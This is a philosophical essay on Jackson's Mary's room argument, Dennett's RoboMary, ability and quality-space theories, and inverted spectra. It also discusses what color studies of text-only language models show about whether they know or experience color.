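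RoboMary learns everything about this system and writes software that adds color to her camera images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual color of ripe bananas and inserts the code for it. She compares her registers with those of normal Mark 19s looking at the same objects and corrects any errors. When her color cameras arrive and she turns off the software, she notices no difference.

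The software would fail Dennett's own test, though. If it looked up the usual color of bananas, it would color a blue banana yellow. RoboMary could notice the trick only once she had color cameras, by comparing what they recorded with what she expected.

Critics could also say that RoboMary cheats by giving herself color experiences early. Dennett therefore describes a locked version, whose color registers accept only grays, whether she sees or imagines something. This RoboMary builds a complete model of herself in spare memory. She then looks at a ripe tomato, which appears gray, and records her total response, including everything it leads her to think and do, as state A. Her model is not locked, so it goes into state B, the state she would have been in had she seen the tomato in red. She notes every difference between the two states and adjusts herself until she is in state B.

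State B is, by definition, the state that an experience of red would have produced in her, not the experience itself. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that color cameras will not surprise her.

Dennett makes a similar point with Swamp Mary. Just before her release, lightning happens to put her brain in the state that seeing a red rose would have left it in. When she sees her first rose, it seems familiar. RoboMary reaches the same state through hard work rather than luck.

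Dennett argues that anyone who objects that robots have no color experiences is assuming materialism is false, since on his view people are robots too, "made of robots made of robots."

A bigger problem for the analogy is that RoboMary can rewrite her own internal states, while a human cannot rearrange her neurons just by knowing how they should be arranged. Dennett admits it is "far from obvious" how Mary could use her knowledge. The robot's success would show that nothing about color itself rules out the feat, but not that Mary could do it.

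### Deduction or self-modification

George Graham and Terry Horgan argue that Mary would still be surprised. They imagine her daughter, Mary Mary, who accepts the philosopher Michael Tye's theory that the feel of an experience is a kind of information ready to affect beliefs and desires. If the theory is right, she already understands everything about seeing red and should expect no surprise. But "surely", they write, she would be surprised and delighted by how rich the experience is, so the theory must leave something out. Dennett agrees that she should expect no surprise if the theory is right, but he rejects the claim that she would be surprised, saying that "surely" stands in for an argument they never give.

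The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* offers a response that doesn't depend on Mary being surprised. Even if she recognizes blue at once, she may have formed a new concept at that moment, based on how blue looks to her, and then used her scientific knowledge to connect it with the word "blue". In that case she inferred which color she was seeing without having known how it looks, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete. This response fits the original blue banana story well, where Mary identifies the color from its effects, but it does not answer Dennett's later claim that she had worked out beforehand how the color would look.

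Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, responds to the later claim. He accepts that a person could know what seeing red is like without ever having seen it, as Swamp Mary seems to. But he argues that Jackson needs only the narrower premise that nobody could deduce this knowledge from the physical facts alone. RoboMary uses the physical facts to put herself into a state that already contains the knowledge, rather than deducing it from them.

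Alter illustrates the difference with geometry. One person proves from Euclid's axioms that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. A time-traveling neuroscientist gives another person a device that puts her brain into the state of someone who knows this. The device works only if she thinks about the axioms for a few seconds, so the axioms play a part in both cases, but only the first person has deduced the result.

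Dennett replies that Alter's objection relies on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using knowledge to learn something. Alter answers with a dilemma. If state B contains information about how red looks, RoboMary has given herself the information she was supposed to work out. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how she could learn this by being in state B.

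The dilemma is strong against anyone who thinks that the look of red is something beyond a creature's reactions. Dennett denies that it is, so for him a full account of the reactions leaves nothing for RoboMary to smuggle in. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, also traces the dispute to this disagreement. He thinks the flaw in Dennett's reasoning concerns functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the state it is, rather than the use of "know" in two senses. In particular, the flaw depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

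Few materialists have followed Dennett. *In Defense of type-A Materialism* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) comes close, arguing that Mary makes no discovery on her release. She gains a new way of representing color, but de Sá Pereira does not count this as knowledge.

### Gaining abilities instead of facts

Other physicalists agree with Jackson that Mary gains something important but deny that it is a fact. David Lewis made the best-known case for this in a 1988 essay reprinted in Frankish's *Consciousness*. A person who tastes Vegemite for the first time becomes able to remember the taste, imagine it and recognize it later. Lewis's ability hypothesis is that knowing what an experience is like consists in having such abilities. Laurence Nemirow held a similar view that focused on the ability to imagine the experience.

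On this account, lectures could not teach Mary what red is like because they provide information, and abilities often require more than that. Lewis points out that someone can memorize a geometrical description of a C-38 locomotive and still not recognize one by sight. If recognizing blue is similar, Mary would probably miss the trick with the banana. Lewis and Dennett therefore disagree about what she could do, even though both think all facts are physical.

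Lewis allows that a person could gain the abilities without the experience, through "super-neurosurgery" or magic. RoboMary's changes to herself resemble such surgery, so Lewis could accept that she ends up knowing what red is like but deny that she learned it from information alone.

*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that the hypothesis gets the order backward, because people need to know what an experience is like before they can gain the ability to imagine or recognize it. Alter describes a case that supports this. John has seen red, but a brain injury leaves him unable to imagine, remember or recognize it. He later recovers these abilities without seeing anything red. Alter compares him to people with aphasia who lose their language and later recover the same one, which suggests that John knew what seeing red was like all along. A defender of Lewis could reply that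 John also kept the abilities and was only temporarily unable to use them, like a pianist with a broken hand.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalists choose a third answer, that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. In Tye's example, someone can know there is water ahead without knowing there is H2O ahead, although both beliefs are about the same state of affairs. Similarly, Mary would already have known all about the experience of red under its scientific description, and once she sees red, she would also know it by how red looks.

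### Seeing colors without knowing which is which

In *What Mary Couldn't Know* (1995), Martine Nida-Rümelin separates two things that happen to Mary at the same moment, seeing colors for the first time and learning which of them the sky appears to have. Her example is Marianna, who also grows up without color but, before her release, spends time among arbitrarily colored things, such as abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables. She sees no bananas and no pictures of the sky. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which matches the way a clear sky looks to most people. She might guess the red one, and she finds out only when she goes outside.

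Marianna knows, in a sense, what it is like to see blue, and she knows that people call the sky blue, but she cannot connect the two. If someone handed her a blue banana at this stage, she might see its color and not realize anything was wrong. Color experience alone is therefore not enough to detect the trick, as Dennett's Mary does.

Dennett could not accept this description if Marianna also had all the physical information, because a woman who can identify a blue banana from her own reactions could identify a blue slide in the same way.

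Marianna might also use color structure to solve her problem. If she knew the similarities people see between colors, she could compare them with how similar the colors around her look, much as Kawakita and colleagues matched 93 colors using only the pattern of distances. The yellow slide would probably stand out first because it is the lightest. Color structure would help Mary less, because she sees a single banana and can compare its color only with the black, white and gray things she already knows.

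### What the feat requires, and what a text-only model has

Putting these cases together, to spot the trick in the way that Dennett describes, Mary has to know or be able to do four things:

- She has to know the usual colors of objects, including that bananas are yellow.
- She has to know how colors are related, so that what she knows about one helps her identify others.
- She has to know how a given stimulus, such as light from a blue banana, will affect her own nervous system.
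- She has to be able to detect that effect in herself.

The tests with GPT-3 and PaLM showed that large text-only models do well on the usual colors of objects. These models also capture the broad relations among colors, but they are much less precise about finer distinctions. This knowledge is enough for a written version of the test, in which a model is told that a banana is bright blue and can answer that this is unusual. But the written version tells the model the color, and identifying the color was the hard part for Mary.

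A text-only model gets its information about how colors affect an observer from textbooks, so it can explain, for example, which cells in the human retina respond most to short wavelengths. Mary's notes were about her own nervous system. The equivalent for a model would be information about which internal state a given input will produce in it. Its training text can hardly include this, because people wrote the text before the model existed. Bhalla and colleagues mapped the states that hex codes produce in Llama-3.1-8B, so they have information about the model's reactions that may be unavailable to the model itself.

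RoboMary also had normal Mark 19s to copy. In the color studies, the closest counterpart to those robots is PaliGemma2, the version of Gemma-2-2B that was also trained on images. To do what RoboMary did, Gemma-2-2B would have to work out from text alone how images affect PaliGemma2, then modify itself to match. None of the color experiments involves anything close to this.

A model that receives only text cannot detect a response to a blue banana, because no light or other signal from the banana reaches it. If a camera supplied hex codes, the camera would detect the color. Mary could likewise expose the trick with an instrument that printed the wavelengths of light the banana reflected, without seeing any color or knowing her own response to it.

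In a more demanding experiment, researchers would feed signals from a color sensor directly into a text-only model's internal layers, without codes, captions or other labels, and then ask the model to name the colors. If it succeeded, it would have matched the pattern of the new signals to what it had learned from text, which is how Marianna might identify her slides. The usual way of adding vision would not test this, because developers train the model on pictures paired with text, and the text supplies the names.

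### Whether encoded structure counts as knowledge

It is debatable whether a text-only model *knows* even the usual colors of objects or the relations among colors. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes that language models can have tacit knowledge, a concept she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule.

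A traditional computer program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and uses it to answer a question. To conform to a rule, a system only needs to behave in a way that fits the rule. For example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to one about slitted pupils, and we might not be able to tell from its answers alone which feature it uses, if either. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no statement of the rule but has some internal structure that corresponds to the rule and guides the system's behavior.

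Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding argues that current language models can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. In one study she discusses, researchers edited a model's internal association for the Eiffel Tower so that it placed the tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The single edit changed several related answers, as one would expect if they all depended on the same internal structure.

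By this standard, most of the evidence about color is incomplete. Most studies of vectors found structure but did not show that it guides the model's answers. Similarity ratings describe the model's behavior without identifying its cause. The experiment by Bhalla and colleagues comes closest, but it tracked only color names. To match the Eiffel Tower result, an experiment would also have to show that shifting a color's vector changes the model's answers about how that color compares with others.

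Budding notes that some philosophers would not call this knowledge. On a common view, knowledge is justified true belief, which requires having the relevant concepts. For example, a person cannot know that Paris is the capital of France without some idea of what a capital is. Tacit knowledge does not require such concepts, since a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it.

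If the term is acceptable, it fits a model's color structure better than it fits the knowledge Dennett credits to Mary. She can state that knowledge, reason from it and use it to predict her own thoughts. A language model can also state some facts about color, such as that orange lies between red and yellow. But it may be unable to describe the structure that researchers find in its vectors, and nobody has shown that it can reason from that structure as Mary does from her notes.

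### Harnad's objection

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would reject the comparison with Mary at an earlier point. In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me*, he argues that Mary's words have meaning for her because she can see, even if only in black, white and gray. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, still had touch and movement. People who have grounded some words through their senses and movement can learn others from definitions. For example, they can understand what a "peekaboo unicorn" is from words like "horse", "horn" and "vanish", although nobody could ever observe one. Harnad says ChatGPT has no grounded words to start from, so it can't learn what words mean from definitions.

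Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, similarly calls language models an artificial version of Mary, but one that lacks much more than she does. Mary can draw on her other experiences to understand color, as Keller did when she associated pink with a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze.

Harnad's objection is compatible with all the evidence of color structure in models. He says ChatGPT's training text got its structure from people whose words were grounded, so he can accept that a model picks up their arrangement of colors. But he denies that the arrangement is about colors for the model. If he is right, a text-only model doesn't know that bananas are yellow, even if it always answers correctly.

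A model connected to a camera and a robot arm could link the word "green" to green things. Harnad thinks it would still not understand the word, because understanding also requires that it feel like something to see green and to mean "green". Dennett rejects this extra requirement. He would accept in principle that a machine could know what seeing blue is like, provided that it had all the right reactions. A text-only model fails his test too, because it lacks those reactions.

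William Rapaport holds a view directly opposed to Harnad's claim about the senses. He argued in 1988 that a computer could understand language purely by manipulating symbols, and *Semantics as Syntax* (Rapaport, 2017) defends the position again. If meaning consists in relations among symbols, a model with the right relations among its color words already has much of their meaning. The color studies support the idea that such relations can be learned from text. They cannot settle whether meaning consists only of relations, because Harnad and Rapaport could accept every result and still disagree about that.

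Another possible reply to Harnad starts from the community of speakers instead of the individual. *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* discusses Derek Ball's argument that people can have concepts of color experience partly because they belong to a community that uses the words. Mary could then have the concept of seeing red before her release, which Alter thinks would require at most some adjustment to the knowledge argument. Ball's idea might extend to language models, which use color words much as the community does, but it is unclear whether a model belongs to that community in the relevant sense. Even if it did, membership would not teach it what red looks like, because Mary could have the same concept in her room and still not know that.

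## Whether structure settles how a color looks

Harnad and Rapaport disagree about whether relations among symbols are enough for meaning. Philosophers have a similar dispute about color experience. Suppose someone knew exactly how similar any two colors look to people with typical vision. On one view, this would settle what red looks like, because a color's look is just its similarities to and differences from other colors. On the opposing view, each color also has a quality of its own that no list of relations could convey.

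### Colors as places in a space

Austen Clark, in *Sensory Qualities* (1993), and David Rosenthal, in several later works, developed the view that a color's place among other colors fixes its quality. Their quality-space theories start from which stimuli a perceiver can tell apart and which look more alike. These comparisons define a space, and each quality is a position in it. Orange is the quality between red and yellow, at certain distances from every other color.

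The idea has spread beyond philosophy. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) lists ten names that researchers use for such spaces, including "qualia spaces" and "phenomenal spaces" (qualia are the qualities of experiences, such as how red looks). *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes a recent version of the idea, which holds that an experience is best understood through its relations to other experiences.

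Paul Churchland tied the color space to the brain by proposing that a color sensation is a pattern of activity in cells that contrast red with green, blue with yellow, and light with dark. In a 2005 paper, he used this theory to predict unfamiliar experiences. For example, staring at a yellow patch tires some of these cells, so someone who then looks at a black surface should see a blue as dark as black, which no ordinary surface produces. He included colored figures so that readers could try it. If the prediction is right, he learned something about a new experience in advance from the structure, although he already knew what blue and black look like.

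None of these theories implies that a text-only model has color experience. Clark and Rosenthal describe qualities that a perceiver uses to tell stimuli apart, and Churchland describes nerve cells that respond to light. Rosenthal also thinks color qualities can occur unconsciously, and that a person becomes conscious of them only through a further thought about their own state. A model could therefore reproduce every similarity between colors and still lack what these theories require for color experience.

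### What words can convey

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, argued in his 1932 lectures *Form and Content* that language can communicate only structure. A speaker can say that orange lies between red and yellow, and a listener can compare this with their own experience, but the words do not convey the color itself. Jackson similarly accepted that lectures could teach Mary how different yellow is from blue but not how either looks.

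Schlick and Jackson drew opposite conclusions from this. Jackson thought Mary was missing a fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the logical positivists, Schlick's philosophical movement, sometimes used the claim that two people's color experiences are swapped as an example of a claim nobody could verify. Their theory of meaning makes such a claim meaningless. On this view, an archive of text would leave out the content of color experience, but not any fact that someone could have stated.

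Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, thought that science could describe everything through structure. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), he imagined a railway map that shows which stations are connected but gives no names. A reader could identify many stations by counting the lines that meet at each one and comparing the pattern with the real network. If two stations still had the same position in the pattern, the reader could add other relations, such as telephone lines. Label-free matching identifies colors in much the same way, using distances between colors instead of railway lines. Both methods fail if the pattern is symmetrical and no further relation breaks the symmetry.

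### Swapping red and green

John Locke described a case of this kind in the seventeenth century. He imagined that a violet looks to one person the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both people learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they use the words the same way. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum.

A perfectly symmetrical hue circle would allow such a swap. Suppose that red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple are evenly spaced around a circle. We can reflect the circle so that red trades places with green, orange with yellow, and blue with purple. The reflection preserves every distance between colors. For example, red and orange are neighbors, and so are green and yellow, the colors they trade places with. Someone who knew only the distances could not tell which point was red and which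 was green.

Human color space is less symmetrical than this, as C. L. Hardin emphasized in *Color for Philosophers* (1988). The psychologist Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, works out which swaps would remain undetectable as people report more about their experience:

| What people can report | Swaps that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| How similar hues look on an even circle | Any rotation or reflection |
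| Also which hues look unmixed | 7 |
| Also lightness and saturation | 3 |
| Also basic color terms, if these reflect experience | None |

The second row depends on the fact that red, yellow, green and blue each have a shade that looks pure, while orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Suppose the whole rainbow were reversed for one person, so that things we call purple gave them the experience other people have of red. They would say that purple looks pure and red looks mixed, which would give them away. (Palmer counts eight possibilities at this stage, but one is a full turn that changes nothing.)

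Lightness rules out more swaps. Vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue, so someone who experienced the two in reverse would call vivid blue lighter, unless black and white were also reversed. Three swaps remain. One reverses red and green, another reverses both blue and yellow and black and white, and the third reverses all three pairs.

Swapped color experiences may be detectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between green and yellow. Someone with red and green swapped would have too few experiences for some of the bluish reds, and so would fail to tell apart colors that other people can. Dark yellow also looks brown, which seems like a different color, whereas dark blue still looks blue.

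Basic color terms are weaker evidence. English has the basic words "orange" and "purple" but no equally basic word for yellow-green or blue-green. If this reflects how colors look, a person with red and green swapped should find the vocabulary strange. Palmer doubts that the person would notice, because a lifetime of using the usual words might make those words seem natural.

He also suggests that such people may exist. One genetic variant puts the pigment of the medium-wavelength cones into the long-wavelength cones, and another does the reverse. Either alone causes red-green color blindness, but someone with both would have the two pigments exchanged. Nobody has identified such a person. Even if someone did, red might not look green to that person, because the brain might adjust to the exchanged signals as it develops.

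The details of human vision don't matter to some philosophers who use the inverted spectrum to attack functionalism, because they need only a possible creature whose experiences could be swapped without any change in behavior. Sydney Shoemaker suggested a creature that sees only black, white and gray, and Ned Block suggested people whose color space is more even than ours. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical, which would rule out such a swap in these cases too.

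### Is my red your red?

The asymmetry of human color space lets researchers test whether two groups of people could have their color experiences swapped. In a simple example, three people rate the differences between a tomato, an orange and a blueberry. One has typical vision. Another has the typical experiences of red and orange, but the wrong way around. The last has three qualities that the others have never experienced, though the differences among them are the same as among the typical viewer's colors:

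| Pair | Typical | Red and orange swapped | Other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and orange | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tomato and blueberry | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Orange and blueberry | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Label-free matching exposes the swap by pairing the typical viewer's tomato with the swapped viewer's orange, whereas ordinary correlation would show only that the ratings disagree. But label-free matching pairs every object correctly for the person whose experiences have different qualities, because that person's ratings are identical to the typical viewer's. A correct match can therefore rule out a rearrangement of the same experiences, but two people's experiences could still differ in quality while having the same arrangement.

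In their study of 93 colors, Kawakita and colleagues say that two people whose color structures match may still have different color experiences. They also conjecture that if the structures do not match, the experiences must differ. That may be true of the real structures, but a failed match between two sets of ratings is weaker evidence, because noise alone can prevent a match.

Kawakita and colleagues also acknowledge that similarity ratings may draw on concepts as well as experience. Blind people's judgments produce a color wheel, which shows that concepts alone can account for much of the structure. The participants in the 93-color study were looking at the colors, but some of their agreement could still come from a shared language.

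The study compared only groups, and a few people with unusual color structures would hardly affect a group's average. The researchers told the University of Tokyo that they plan to compare individuals next.

The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to reading this research as showing that people whose experiences have the same structure have identical experiences. He notes that *New Scientist* called the study the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of color. The researchers' own statement is weaker, so his objection applies less to it.

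Allen also argues that a single difference in a structure changes relations throughout it. This is a problem for anyone who identifies a color with its place among all the others. If one person can distinguish a few more greens than another, their color spaces differ slightly, so on this view even their experiences of red would differ. A structuralist could reply that nearly the same position means nearly the same quality, but they would then have to explain how to compare positions in two different spaces.

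### Why a perfect match is not enough

Palmer calls the limit on such tests the isomorphism constraint. Two sets of experiences are isomorphic if we can pair their members one to one so that every relation in one set also holds in the other. He conjectures that behavior can reveal how someone's experiences relate to one another, but nothing more about what they are like. Two people with isomorphic color experiences would make all the same judgments about colors, even if the experiences themselves differed. He even allows that one of them might have no color experience at all.

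He compares this with three-dimensional projective geometry, where every theorem remains true if "point" and "plane" are swapped throughout. The theorems describe how points and planes are related but do not determine which things are the points.

Brain measurements do not remove this limit. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity while 15 people looked at shades of red, green and yellow. Because the responses were similar across brains, they could predict which color a person was seeing from that person's brain activity. But Bartels says the results cannot show how it feels to see red. If two people's brains differed, researchers would still have no independent way to find out whether their experiences differed too.

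Comparisons within one person are easier. Palmer imagines a drug that swaps the pigments in two types of cone. A person who took it would presumably report that blood now looks green and grass looks red, because they would remember how these things looked before. If another person were born with the same arrangement, we might infer that the world has always looked this way to them. This inference assumes that people with the same relevant biology have the same experiences. Palmer finds this assumption plausible, but nobody can check it by comparing the two people's experiences directly.

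The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn from perception only the structure of the physical world, not what has that structure. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure, if it has enough members, because we are free to choose the relations. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things the world contains.

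For example, we could assign a telephone number to each of 93 colors and define the "distance" between two numbers as the difference people see between their colors. The telephone numbers would then have exactly the structure of human color similarity, but we would learn nothing about telephone numbers, because we put the structure there ourselves.

Researchers who study language models can make a milder version of this mistake. The linear mapping from the 2021 study may be an example, since random word vectors might have worked nearly as well. Representational similarity analysis is safer, because researchers choose the measure of similarity between vectors without using information about color. If the vectors for "red" and "orange" are close by that measure, their closeness does not depend on the comparison with human vision.

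Defenders of structure usually answer Newman by limiting which relations count. Carnap required his basic relations to be ones that people can experience. Kleiner (2025) argues that Newman's problem does not arise in consciousness science if researchers define the structure of experience correctly. The definition in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* is meant to link the mathematics to experience itself. A natural way to make that link is to count two colors as close only if someone experiences them as similar, which excludes the telephone numbers.

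This answer works for people because we already accept that they have experiences, but it cannot show that a language model has any. To apply it to a model, we would first have to know whether the model experiences the closeness of two vectors as a similarity.

### Filling a gap and starting from nothing

Structure may still tell someone how a new color looks if they already know similar ones. In 1739, David Hume imagined a person who has seen every shade of blue except one. If we arranged the other shades from darkest to lightest, the person would notice a larger step where the missing shade belongs. Hume thought they could then imagine the missing shade, even though this broke his rule that simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions.

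CIELAB shows why this would not help Mary. Suppose the blues differ only in lightness, with values of 30, 40, 60 and 70. The person can imagine the missing shade at 50 as halfway between 40 and 60. Mary has seen only grays, which are zero on both the red-green and blue-yellow axes. Any average of grays is also zero on both, so it is another gray. She could fill in a missing gray, but she has no experience of how red differs from gray.

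A person with some color experience may also be unable to fill in certain missing colors. Green lies between yellow and blue on the hue circle, but pure green doesn't look like a mixture of the two. Someone who had seen yellow and blue could know exactly where green belongs and still be unable to imagine it. Hume's example is persuasive because the missing shade is so close to familiar ones.

GPT-3 did something superficially similar when it named colors from outside the region in its prompt, but it was filling a gap among color codes and had never seen the colors themselves.

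### Three claims about a model

Three claims about color in language models are easy to confuse: that a model represents the structure of human color experience, that it has internal states with that structure, and that it experiences color.

A textbook that listed all 4,278 ratings for the 93 colors in alphabetical order would represent the structure without having anything in it arranged like a color wheel, while pins on a board could have that arrangement without representing anything. A toddler sees colors without knowing how other people compare them.

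These claims also rest on different evidence. Using GPT-4's ratings, 91.4 percent of the colors could be matched correctly with those in people's ratings, which is good evidence that the model has information about the structure of human color similarity. Studies of vectors support the claim that some text-only models have internal states with part of this structure. Neither result is direct evidence of color experience, and Allen points out that such matches do not imply that language models consciously experience color.

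In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which asks whether language models have beliefs and desires, Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein use the color results mainly to defend the claim about representation. On structural theories, a mental state represents something only if its relations to other states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the studies by Patel and Pavlick and by Abdou and colleagues show such mirroring for color. They accept that structure alone may not be enough, because several networks of properties could have the same structure, so they propose combining it with other conditions, such as causal connections to the world.

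They argue that text can provide these connections. A causal chain runs from cats, through what people write about them, to the model's internal states. Something can also be represented without causing its representation. A barometer represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A capable model might also form hypotheses about what produced its training text, much as scientists do about things they cannot observe.

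Their case has a few weaknesses on color. The match between BERT-era models and CIELAB is weak, and copying the name of the nearest color code could account for part of GPT-3's success. They also draw evidence for different conditions from different models. Their best evidence that internal states affect a model's behavior comes from a small model trained on the board game Othello, whose moves changed when its internal record of the board was edited. This does not show that the color structure in BERT affects BERT's output.

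It is also unclear what the color structure would represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* follows Rosenthal in linking similarities among color experiences to patterns in what those experiences represent, such as wavelengths. But *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* points out that wavelengths lie along a line, which does not match the loop that colors form. If a model's colors also form a loop, the model may be representing how people see and describe colors more than any physical property of colored things.

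### What is missing, and what is in dispute

Philosophers on every side of this debate could agree that a text-only model receives no light from colored objects, so it cannot find the red apple in a bowl by looking. They could also agree that it has none of the bodily and emotional reactions that colors cause in people, even if it can describe them. The best evidence from such models also shows a coarser color structure than people have.

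They disagree about whether anything would still be missing if engineers supplied all of this. Palmer has also proposed a "color machine", an imagined device meant to show that a system could match human color judgments without color experience. Viger (1999) replies in *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* that the example greatly underestimates how complex a system with the full structure of human color experience would have to be. He argues that the brain produces experience by processes that science can investigate, and that this supports functionalism. Another reply, *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), accepts that the isomorphism constraint limits what outside evidence can show about color experience, but adds that functionalists have always argued for such limits. It also argues that the nature of color experience depends on relations outside color space,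 which might include how colors affect attention, memory and mood.

On this last view, a table of similarities between colors is only a small part of the relevant structure, even if it matches human ratings perfectly. GPT-4's ratings then provide little evidence about whether a complete structure would be enough for experience, because GPT-4 has not been shown to have one.

On some theories, even a complete functional match would not be enough for a language model to experience color. Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in a physical system, so experience depends on how the hardware works. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) considers how research on similarity judgments might complement this theory. The theory's supporters generally deny that ordinary digital computers are conscious to any significant degree,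 whatever programs they run. They could agree with Clark and Rosenthal that structure determines how red looks and still deny that a language model on such a computer sees red.
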